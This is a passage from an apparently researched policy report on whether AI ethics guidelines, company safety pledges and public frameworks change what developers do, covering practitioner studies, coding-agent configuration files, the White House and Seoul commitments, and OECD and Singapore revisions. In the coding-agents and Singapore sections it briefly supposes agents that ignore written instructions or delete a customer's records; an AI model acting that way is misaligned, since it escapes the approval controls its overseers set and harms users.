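Group discussion is another possibility. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system in which small groups discuss the ethics of technology design with role-playing AI agents. The researchers tried it with 15 groups and reported that participants became more sensitive to ethical issues and considered a wider range of them. One participant said that opportunities to discuss ethics were rare. This modestly supports training, but people who have just discussed ethics are likely to say that they notice it more, and the study, like the experiment on accountability, ended before anyone built anything.

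### What 161 studies of practitioners found

Because experiments are rare, most of the evidence comes from asking people who work on AI about their jobs. The review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the fullest account of this evidence. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases and specialised journals, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies that collected evidence from people in industry and left out papers that only built or tested a tool. Two of the reviewers annotated the papers, and the whole group helped sort the findings into themes.

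The 106 interview studies had 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 papers and workshops in 26, sometimes alongside interviews. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews alone can't show whether a team's models treat people any better, because the developers may not know.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft created Fairlearn, one of the fairness toolkits the review discusses. All nine had also published studies that qualified for inclusion, so they were partly reviewing their own work. The review's conclusions don't flatter the industry, which makes it less likely that these ties distorted the results, but the ties are still a reason to treat its favorable findings more cautiously than its critical ones.

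The review also gives inconsistent figures for where participants came from. In one place, it reports that 130 of the 161 papers, or about 80%, included people from the United States. In another, it reports that 38.42% of studies recruited there, and it does not explain the difference. Americans are the largest group on either count, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia.

In their review, Deng and colleagues cite a comparison in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners expected it to reduce income gaps between regions. They count the Chinese answers as low awareness of responsible AI work, but those answers could equally reflect a different judgement about the same technology.

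#### Greater awareness

Studies published between 2019 and 2022 often found developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked. Some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, most participants knew about these issues and could explain why they mattered, even if ethics was not part of their job.

Early and late studies are hard to compare because they involve different people. In a 2024 survey, a larger share of respondents considered fairness important than in a 2019 survey, but the two recruited respondents differently. Researchers in 2024 could also interview people with job titles in responsible AI that hardly existed five years earlier, and these people are bound to be aware of responsible AI.

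Emmanuelle Vaast's *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (2025) avoids much of this problem by interviewing some developers twice. She conducted 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, 26 practitioners took part in both years, and they perceived a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue, regardless of their experience with it.

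Repeat interviews make it much less likely that the shift came from recruiting keener participants. But ChatGPT was released between the two rounds, and the publicity around it may have done more than any guideline to make developers think about ethics. Fewer than half of those interviewed in 2020 seem to have taken part again, and people who had lost interest may have been less willing to return. Vaast also found that developers often felt torn about what to do, because they could see reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action.

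Developers may also be aware of different issues than the people their systems affect. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which AI practitioners were more likely than the American public to put fairness ahead of a system's performance. The public gave higher priority to safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. A team could therefore become much more conscientious by its own standards without addressing its users' main concerns.

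#### More formal roles, but little training or support

In the early studies, developers discovered biases by chance or discussed fairness informally. Some had instructions to respond to public embarrassments rather than look for problems. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established procedures for testing fairness, and companies have hired engineers, designers and policy analysts specifically for responsible AI work. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets, similar to what ethics workers had wanted in earlier interviews.

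Training has not kept up with the expertise practitioners need. More than 120 of the 161 papers found that expertise lacking, including among people whose job was responsible AI. Interviews from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly found developers who wanted to use fairness toolkits but did not understand how the measures in them differed. Practitioners with a background in law or design understood the policy but could not turn it into instructions for engineers. Generative AI has made this worse, because it is harder to define a fair answer from a chatbot than a fair decision about a loan.

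More than 120 papers also reported that companies gave responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff and had to fit their evaluations into schedules that product managers set. Start-ups had even less time and money for the work. Studies from 2024 and 2025 still contain these complaints, and many of the nine practitioners Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* described limited enforcement of ethical standards.

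These findings don't favour any one explanation of the gap. More than 100 papers found that tools and guidelines were too abstract for daily work, which supports those who want better methods. The complaints about priorities support those who blame incentives. Practitioners usually reported both problems, so a company that fixed only one might see little improvement.

### Coding agents

Most studies in the review cover older kinds of AI, such as models that predict or classify, and very few examine work inside companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. The studies also predate much of the current use of coding agents, AI systems that write, test and document software with varying amounts of human supervision. When an agent does the work, a guideline has to influence the agent as well as the developer.

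Developers give these agents standing instructions in configuration files. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to find passages that matched any of the Australian government's eight voluntary AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. They found such passages in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

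Those percentages are a generous measure of ethics. A single matching section was enough for a file to count, and the researchers estimated that about 15% of the files they flagged did not qualify. Many of the instructions may simply be good engineering. "Accountability" mostly meant that the agent must get a person's approval before acting, which a developer may want only to protect their code. "Transparency" mostly meant that the agent should report its work honestly to the developers, not that the finished software should be explainable to its users. The files rarely mentioned society or the environment.

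Even so, the instructions are far more specific than most ethics guidelines. "Ask before you delete anything" leaves much less room for interpretation than "be accountable". Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow the instructions, and they suggest that developers use permission settings for the most important ones. These settings can block an agent until someone approves its next step, so they work even if the agent would ignore a written instruction.

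Coding agents may also make developers less likely to notice ethical issues, and *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) calls for research into whether they do. Programming involves many small choices with ethical consequences, such as how long to keep personal data or how easily a disabled person can use a screen. Suppose an agent at the hiring company writes code that stores every rejected applicant's résumé indefinitely. A developer who would have questioned this while writing the code themselves may approve it without noticing the choice. If this happens often, the rise in awareness since 2019 will matter less than it seems to.

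### The NeurIPS impact statement

Developers could ignore most of the guidelines in these studies with little consequence. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, was stricter and required every submitted paper to include a broader impact statement covering its possible effects on society, both good and bad. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) reports that the conference gave authors limited official advice on the statements, though it linked to two unofficial guides. Authors who believed their theoretical work had no foreseeable consequences for society could write a sentence saying so. The statement did not count towards the page limit.

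The conference would not reject a paper solely because of a poor statement, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns about the research. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets.

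The process had consequences, at least for the few papers that reached the advisers, roughly one submission in 700. The threat of rejection is serious for a researcher whose career depends on publishing. But the conference introduced the statement and the ethics advisers together, so we can't tell from the figures whether writing a statement made anyone think differently about their work. The advisers might have found the same problems without the statements.

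Researchers began studying the requirement almost immediately. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020) surveyed researchers about how they had approached the task, to help improve the next version. The organisers of the 2021 conference then did their own review, which considered a survey of authors, views expressed at a workshop, similar efforts in other fields and discussions with researchers.

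*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) describes how the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, which also covers matters such as whether others can reproduce the results. They still expected authors to discuss harmful effects on society but let them choose where in the paper to do so. The new rule was looser about format but tighter in requiring authors to answer questions about more of their research practices.

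The organisers tried a rule for a year, consulted the people who had to follow it, looked at what other fields did, and published a revision with an account of how they had reached it. This process is close to ideal for people who want guidelines to change continually, but the organisers lacked evidence about effects. Surveys and workshops can show that authors found a statement confusing or burdensome, but not whether it led anyone to abandon a harmful project or choose a safer dataset. The organisers could therefore make the rule easier to follow without knowing whether either version improved the research.

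### Awareness, procedures and results

Guidelines probably contributed to the rise in awareness. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, Australian practitioners had learned about fairness, transparency and accountability partly from their government's voluntary AI ethics principles. In the United States and the United Kingdom, people often first heard about responsible AI when their employer introduced a policy on it. This is evidence that unenforced principles have some effect. However, European practitioners were more consistently aware, and they usually mentioned data protection law.

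The evidence that guidelines change procedures is thinner but still useful. Product teams said that Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a practical manual for designers, revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. In a 2024 study, data scientists and product managers rewrote a fairness checklist to suit their own projects, whereas an earlier study had found that such checklists rarely became part of daily work. Both guides gave people something specific to do, which supports the view that developers need methods. However, this evidence comes from teams that were willing to use the guides.

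Hardly anyone has measured whether the resulting systems are better, and some studies give reason to doubt that they are. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked. Participants in another study tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex. An engineer at the hiring company who did this would be aware of the problem and trying to address it, but the model could still give a woman a lower score for a career gap, and the engineer would find this harder to notice without the column.

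## Do companies keep the pledges they sign?

Outsiders can check a company's voluntary commitments more easily than its developers' daily choices. Researchers have most thoroughly checked the eight commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included security testing, protecting models from theft and labeling AI-generated images, and they were to last until laws covered the same issues. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

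### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The commitments fill three pages and don't define what counts as keeping them, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions. One was whether a company limits access to a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model, to staff who need it. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

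The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the others had had at least 15 months. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that made neither got full marks automatically |
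| Report models' capabilities, limits and risks | 64% | All 16 described capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real power |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; two shared non-public information with the government |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming") | 35% | Two covered all the risks on the White House's list |
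| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None had a qualifying programme to help citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten scored zero |

The last commitment, protecting model weights, has two figures because the paper's text gives Palantir, a data analysis company, zero while its tables give it full marks. The commitment ranks last either way. The top-ranked commitment's result is less impressive than it looks because half the companies didn't make audio or images. The other half averaged 84%, which was still the best result for any commitment.

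Adobe, for example, scored one point out of two, or 50%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws in its AI. The researchers gave one point for setting up a bounty, contest or prize for finding such flaws, and one for adding AI to an existing bounty programme. Adobe had extended its existing programme to Firefly, its image generator, but had not set up a new one.

This scoring seems too harsh. As Wang and colleagues quote the commitment, companies promised to set up a new scheme *or* extend an old one, so Adobe had done what it promised. So had Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, which also got one point each. If either action earned full marks, the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%.

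The researchers also relied only on what companies had chosen to publish and counted unreported actions as failures, so a score of 53% may understate how many of their promises companies kept. Salesforce, for example, got no point for its bounty programme because it did not specify that the programme covered AI systems, though it may have. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights.

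Some scores may be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A year after the first companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders. The companies could have told her about work they hadn't published, so her findings make it a little less likely that the low scores are due only to companies not publishing what they did.

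Neither check can show that signing changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that followed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the highest scorers may have promised only what they were already doing.

### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a pledge that should have been easier to check. A framework sets out a company's rules for testing its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set the deadline as the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Four more companies signed later.

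About a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The framework from Elon Musk's company xAI was still a draft. Of the other eight signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on devices. The index listed nothing from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

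The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the original 16 companies more strictly because it checked what their frameworks contained as well as whether they existed. It found that ten had failed to fulfil some part of the pledge, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic.

The deadline probably made a difference. More than half of the frameworks came out in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). All 12 were on METR's list by that March, so the companies that published in 2025 must have done so within a few weeks of the deadline. But the deadline had little effect on the others. When METR listed the frameworks in December 2025, xAI had replaced its draft, but the same eight companies were still missing or had published only part of what they promised.

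Accounts differ on whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists it as having published one and begun to carry it out, an assessment based partly on companies' survey answers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports, as METR does, that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

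Besides publishing a framework, the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold set in advance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found no capability thresholds in three of the frameworks, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. This isn't necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways.

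Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five large developers had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, as legal deadlines approached, but the institute still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers also judged that four of the developers had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. The Seoul pledge lets a company change its approach if it publicly explains why, so a company can abandon much of what it first published and still claim to have kept the pledge.

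### Precision, deadlines and cost

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, suit each company's role and require public evidence. This would make pledges easier to check, but their scores don't show that companies keep precise promises more often. Twelve of the 16 companies received passing scores for "advancing AI safety research", a very vague promise. Two received passing scores for red-teaming, where the White House gave a fairly specific list of risks to cover. More precise pledges may well lead to lower but more meaningful scores.

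The burden a pledge places on a company seems to matter more. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which is also how they sell them. Only five reported safety evaluations, which take work and might put customers off. This pattern fits the view that weak enforcement causes the gap. But rewards for reporting flaws don't fit the pattern well. They cost a large technology company little, and companies have no reason to keep them secret because they are meant to attract reports, yet the researchers could find none at half the companies.

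The Seoul pledge is the only evidence that deadlines work. Unlike the White House commitments, it had a deadline, but it also asked for a document, which is much easier to produce than secure storage for model weights. Governments and journalists were paying attention when the date arrived. Any of these could explain why most of the companies published their documents.

The type of company may also matter. The six White House signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The forum's members are mostly very large companies, and the commitments suited them better, since a firm that hardly develops models has few weights to protect.

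Two pledges are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially since ten companies signed both. It would help if signatories published an account of their existing practices on the day they signed. Wang and colleagues suggest a report six months after signing, and comparing the two would show what had changed.

### The pledges of 2026

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new pledge at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The four-point plan is built around independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it also calls for oversight by company boards. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not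 among the six.

The audits are a clear improvement on 2023, when nobody had the job of checking. How much the public learns from them will depend on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors may publish. Because the pledge is only "morally binding", a company faces no legal penalty under it if an audit goes badly. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mentions scope for federal legislation later. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the pledge as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

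The pledge is only about two months old, so it is too early to judge whether the six companies are complying. Their earlier records are mixed. Five scored between 50% and 83% on the 2023 commitments. xAI, the sixth, hadn't signed those and had only a draft framework a month after the Seoul deadline.

The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles III held in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published them on December 4. The ten principles include human accountability, care for the environment and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

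It isn't clear that anyone signed the ten AI principles King Charles unveiled. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the text lists no signatories and has no means of enforcement. The foundation names companies whose staff took part in the discussions, and it quotes an OpenAI executive who "welcomes" the principles but doesn't promise anything specific.

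The foundation's announcement sets no date for a review and describes no way to check compliance. It presents the principles as values people can use to judge their choices, and says they are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. The principles are therefore closer to the Montréal Declaration than to the White House commitments, and their call for "prudence at the frontier" is as hard to check as the declaration's call for solidarity.

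## Do public bodies and professional societies revise their guidelines?

The Dumfries House Principles set no date for a review, but many older guidelines included a promise of one. It is easy to check whether a body has published a new version. It is harder to find out whether that version changes what developers are expected to do, and whether the people who wrote it knew what developers had done under the old one.

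### The OECD's two revisions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles on May 22, 2019. Five principles address people and organisations that develop or use AI, and five recommendations address governments. None is legally binding. The OECD's governing Council told its digital policy committee to report within five years on how countries were carrying out the principles and recommendations. The Council did not promise to revise the text, but it gave the committee the job of checking whether the text still worked.

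The OECD Council made its first revision before the report, on November 8, 2023, when it changed the definition of an AI system. According to the history printed with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the new definition includes "content" among a system's possible outputs to make clear that the principles apply to generative AI. The definition also covers systems with implicit objectives and systems that keep changing after release. A summary of a job applicant is content, so the hiring company could no longer argue that its language model falls outside the principles because the model makes no prediction or decision.

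The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both soon adopted the new definition, according to the committee's report to the OECD Council (OECD, 2024). The OECD probably acted before its five-year review because EU lawmakers were finishing the Act that autumn.

The committee delivered that report in April 2024, and the Council adopted a wider revision on May 3, less than three weeks before the five years were up. The OECD (2024) gave the emergence of general-purpose and generative AI as the main reason. Under the revision, developers should have ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The committee traced this addition to the debate about losing control of AI at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The new text also covers misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and adds labour and intellectual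 property rights to the risks developers should manage.

Some of the edits weaken the requirements. Developers once had to address "bias" and now have to address only "harmful bias". The change is reasonable, since any model that sorts people favours some over others, but it lets developers dispute whether a particular bias is harmful. The edits to the transparency principle strengthen it in some ways and weaken it in others.

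| Who needs the information | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Enough "to foster a general understanding of AI systems" | The same, "including their capabilities and limitations" |
| People affected by a system | Enough for them "to understand the outcome" | Plain information, "where feasible and useful", on "sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" |
| People adversely affected | Enough to challenge the outcome, based on "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it | Enough to "challenge its output" |

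Suppose the hiring company's model rejects an applicant. Under the 2019 text, she should get a plain account of the factors and logic behind the decision so that she can challenge it. Under the 2024 text, she should still get information that lets her challenge it, but the plain account is now a separate item that applies only "where feasible and useful". A company that uses a large language model could say that explaining its logic isn't feasible. But where the account is feasible, it should now also cover the sources of the data, and every applicant should get it, including those with nothing to challenge.

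The OECD describes this edit as a clarification. The committee's report had proposed clarifying what developers should disclose, but did not mention the new condition. Most readers of the OECD's list of changes would therefore miss the condition. A side-by-side table, like the one the Information Processing Society of Japan published for its own code, would have shown it.

### What the OECD knows about practice

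Since 2020 the OECD has asked officials in each country twice a year to report their AI policies. By January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Of the 46 countries that had signed up to the principles, 41 had a national AI strategy. Only a few countries had one in 2017. The committee concluded that countries had made progress on each of the five principles for developers.

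These figures are good evidence that governments have been active, but they provide little information about developers. Under fairness, the committee found that governments had issued "primarily non-binding guidelines or initiatives", so part of the evidence that countries follow this guideline is that they have written other guidelines. Some measures are binding, such as a Dutch rule that public authorities must assess an algorithm's effect on fundamental rights. But the evidence on accountability included a Canadian bill that was still before Parliament, and that bill lapsed in January 2025. An earlier stocktake in 2023 also relied on initiatives that countries had reported to the OECD.

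The committee also sent officials a questionnaire in December 2023. Some said the principles were so broad that they had trouble turning them into practical measures, and others said they lacked expertise or money. One country suggested that more work might be needed to learn whether the principles are effective. Few countries seem to have answered every question, since the chart of AI's main opportunities is based on 17 responses and the chart of its risks on seven. Still, officials whose governments had endorsed the principles had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of using them, so their complaint supports the view that the gap comes partly from a lack of methods.

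The May 2024 revision did little about this complaint, because the new principles are about as general as the old ones. The OECD responded to it separately in June 2026, when it released a website where officials can search for policies that other countries have tried. Interviews and four workshops across Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa informed the site's design. *The OECD AI Policy Toolkit* (2026), a post introducing the site, argues that "the hardest part is rarely agreeing on principles" and that officials need concrete examples of how others made them work. That seems right, but the site is for governments, and an engineer choosing a fairness measure would get little from it.

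The OECD's newest measuring tool has the same limit. *The OECD.AI Index (technical paper)* (2026) offers governments a way to track their progress in carrying out the OECD's AI principles. According to the OECD, the index focuses on the five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research and training workers. It could therefore show that a country pays for more AI research, but not whether companies there explain more of their decisions.

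*Evolving with innovation* (2024), a post on the OECD's AI website, treats the wide adoption of the principles as a sign that they coordinate policy effectively. The spread of the OECD's definition supports this. But the post acknowledges that the principles "alone cannot shape trustworthy AI", and that much depends on how countries write them into strategies and laws.

The OECD's 2024 text was still current in 2026. The committee must next report by May 2029, and then at least every ten years. Its earlier instruction was to report "regularly". The OECD can act sooner, as it did in 2023, but a ten-year gap between compulsory reviews is hard to defend for AI, because the original definition was out of date within five years.

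### Singapore's editions and case studies

Singapore has revised its guidelines faster. Its data protection regulator released a voluntary framework for companies at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, and a second edition at the same event a year later. In *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020), IMDA, the government's media and technology agency, called the framework a living document that would develop as companies used it.

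The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) opens with a list of changes. The regulator added examples from companies to every section and introduced new measures, such as checking whether a model's results can be reproduced. It advised companies to consider whether a harm can be reversed when deciding how closely a person should supervise a system. It also stated that companies should audit an algorithm only when a regulator requests it and there is no other way to learn how the algorithm works. PDPC describes this last change as a clarification, but it leaves little room for the routine audits that supporters of better methods recommend.

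The regulator drew on the experience of organisations that had adopted AI, and on discussions in the expert groups of the European Commission and the OECD. The evidence about practice was mostly favourable, though, because the published examples illustrate how companies followed the recommendations. Other companies can copy good procedures from these examples, but the examples don't show how often companies tried the framework and gave up.

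Singapore has since written separate frameworks for newer technology, including generative AI in 2024 and AI agents in January 2026. The government again promised a living document and invited feedback, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It also asked for case studies of organisations deploying agents responsibly. It updated the agent framework on May 20, 2026, four months after the launch. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the update used industry feedback and added practices and case studies on matters such as systems of several agents, agents supplied by other companies, and people's tendency to trust automated results too readily.

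Four months is quick enough to keep up with the technology. But the government asked for case studies of successes, and a company whose agent had deleted a customer's records would have little reason to report it. Singapore could also collect reports of failures, perhaps anonymously.

### Japan, the European Union, UNESCO and the ACM

Japan's government published its AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, replacing three earlier sets of guidelines, and described them as a living document. It released version 1.01 in November 2024 and version 1.1 in March 2025. Industry was closely involved, and the electronics association JEITA lists helping to prepare the guidelines among its members' activities. This gives the drafters access to people who know what companies do, but those companies also have an interest in rules that suit them.

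In March 2024 the European Commission published guidelines on using generative AI in research. It called them "living guidelines" in the title and promised to update them in response to feedback from researchers. It published a second version in April 2025.

The EU's expert group ran the most systematic trial of a guideline before revising it. Its ethics guidelines of April 2019 included a draft checklist for developers, with questions on topics such as privacy and human oversight. Organisations tried it out in the second half of 2019. More than 350 took part in the process, some through a survey and some through longer interviews, and the group published a revised checklist in July 2020. As with the NeurIPS impact statement, the feedback covered whether the questions were clear and useful, not whether answering them made any AI system fairer.

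The group had also called the guidelines themselves a living document, which implied that they would be updated. But it finished its work in 2020, and the guidelines kept their 2019 wording while the Commission turned to drafting the AI Act. Legislators covered many of the same subjects in rules that companies have to obey, which is arguably better than a second edition.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. UNESCO asks countries to report every four years on what they have done to carry it out, and offers a method for assessing how ready they are to do so. Many countries have used the method, according to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), an annual review by an American research group. An assessment can show that a country has no data protection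 law or no officials who understand AI. Like the OECD's index, the method assesses governments, and its results lead more naturally to advice for a country than to changes in the Recommendation.

The ACM took 26 years to replace its 1992 code of ethics. The 2018 code tells computing professionals to take extraordinary care with the risks of machine learning, a subject few of them had to think about in 1992. It says that if they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it often or not release it. The ACM circulated drafts and took comments from members and the public, so it learned what people thought of the wording. McNamara and colleagues' experiment with the code appeared too late to influence the rewrite. The code asks members to help improve its principles but sets no date for doing so.

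### JEITA's five updates

JEITA, the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association, would come first in any ranking by number of updates. It published a declaration on AI in December 2023 and updated the annex five times by March 2025. The annex, JEITA (2023), records each change:

- In February 2024, the association replaced web addresses with titles that link to the documents, and added guidelines from the government and other organisations.
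- In April, it replaced two government drafts with the final versions, one of them the AI Guidelines for Business, and added a political party's white paper on AI.
- In May, it changed the title of a link to Sony's work on responsible AI.
- In June, it added a link about reducing the energy that AI uses.
- In March 2025, it added several links, including a talk, a Hitachi product page, a bill before the Japanese parliament and version 1.01 of the business guidelines. It also updated an entry on the EU's AI Act, which had come into force.

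The commitments are in two tables near the front. Member companies promise, for example, to carry out their responsibilities as developers, providers or users of AI, and to set up their own systems for governing it. None of the five entries in the log records a change to these tables.

A reasonable test of a revision is whether someone who fully complied with the old version would have to do anything differently under the new one. The OECD's May 2024 text passes this test, since a developer with no way to shut down a harmful system would now have to create one. JEITA's updates fail it and are better described as maintenance, because a company that kept every commitment in December 2023 was still keeping them all in March 2025.

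The updates are still useful. A company following the link to the business guidelines would have found a draft in March 2024 and the final version two months later. JEITA is also more open about its changes than many organisations, since it dates each one and usually names the page. But a living document can be kept up to date in this way for years without anyone reconsidering its commitments, and JEITA doesn't seem to have compared its own with the texts it links to. The annex lists texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and two international standards bodies, and includes a warning that governments and other organisations may revise them, but the log records no such comparison.

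### What separates the bodies that revise

| Text | Promise | Record | Evidence about practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) | Report within five years | New definition in 2023, wider revision in 2024 | Policies reported by governments, and a questionnaire |
| Singapore's frameworks (2019 and 2026) | Living documents | Second edition after a year; agent framework updated after four months | Companies' feedback and case studies, mostly of successes |
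| Japan's business guidelines (2024) | Living document | Versions 1.01 and 1.1 within a year | Advice from companies |
| European Commission's research guidelines (2024) | Updates in response to feedback | Second version after 13 months | Feedback invited from researchers |
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | Living document, with a trial of the checklist | Checklist revised in 2020, guidelines unchanged | Trial with more than 350 participants |
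| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Countries report every four years | Reports and readiness assessments | Governments' own accounts |
| ACM code (1992) | No date set in the current code | Rewritten in 2018 | Comments on drafts |
| JEITA declaration (2023) | Annex updated as needed | Five updates, none recorded to the commitments | Links to members' projects |

The bodies that revised their texts had staff whose job included maintaining those texts. The OECD has a permanent committee and a secretariat, and Singapore and Japan have government agencies. The EU's expert group revised its checklist before it disbanded, but nobody took over the guidelines afterward. Professional societies depend much more on volunteers, which may be why the ACM took so long and why the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence has probably never amended its guidelines. Both societies had ethics committees, so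 having a committee is not enough without a deadline.

A deadline seems to help, as it did with the companies' Seoul pledge. The OECD met its five-year limit with days to spare. Singapore had no formal deadline, but an annual meeting of politicians and executives in Davos may have worked like one. It also helps if other people need the text. The OECD changed its definition ahead of schedule when legislators were looking for one to use. A society whose code nobody has to apply can postpone a rewrite without causing anyone trouble. There are only eight cases, and the richest bodies also have the most staff and attention, so it's impossible to tell which of these conditions matters most.

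Calling a text "living" made little difference by itself to whether it was revised. The EU group's guidelines and NIST's risk management framework were both called "living", but they still have their original wording. The OECD revised its principles twice, although it had promised only a report.

New technology and political events prompted most of the substantive changes. The OECD responded to generative AI and a summit, and Singapore to AI agents. Neither said it was rewriting a principle because developers had been ignoring it. They would have found that hard to say, because they had asked governments what policies they had adopted, or companies what had gone well. Better evidence would require checking a sample of AI systems against one principle before and after a revision. For the OECD's new rule on shutting down harmful systems, this could simply mean asking 50 companies to demonstrate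 that they can shut a system down, and asking them again before the report due in 2029.

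## When companies revise their own rules, do they tighten or loosen them?

Since 2018 companies have both tightened and loosened their safety rules, often in the same revision. A company gains more from making its rules easier to follow than the OECD does, because the OECD doesn't build AI systems, while a company has to follow its own rules and knows what its next product needs. A company also sees its own test results and near misses, so it can learn faster than a committee.

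### Judging a revision

As with JEITA's updates, the first question is whether the new text requires anything different, but here it also matters what the company could now stop doing. A revision can tighten one rule and loosen another, for example by adding a yearly report and dropping a ban, and the two changes don't cancel out.

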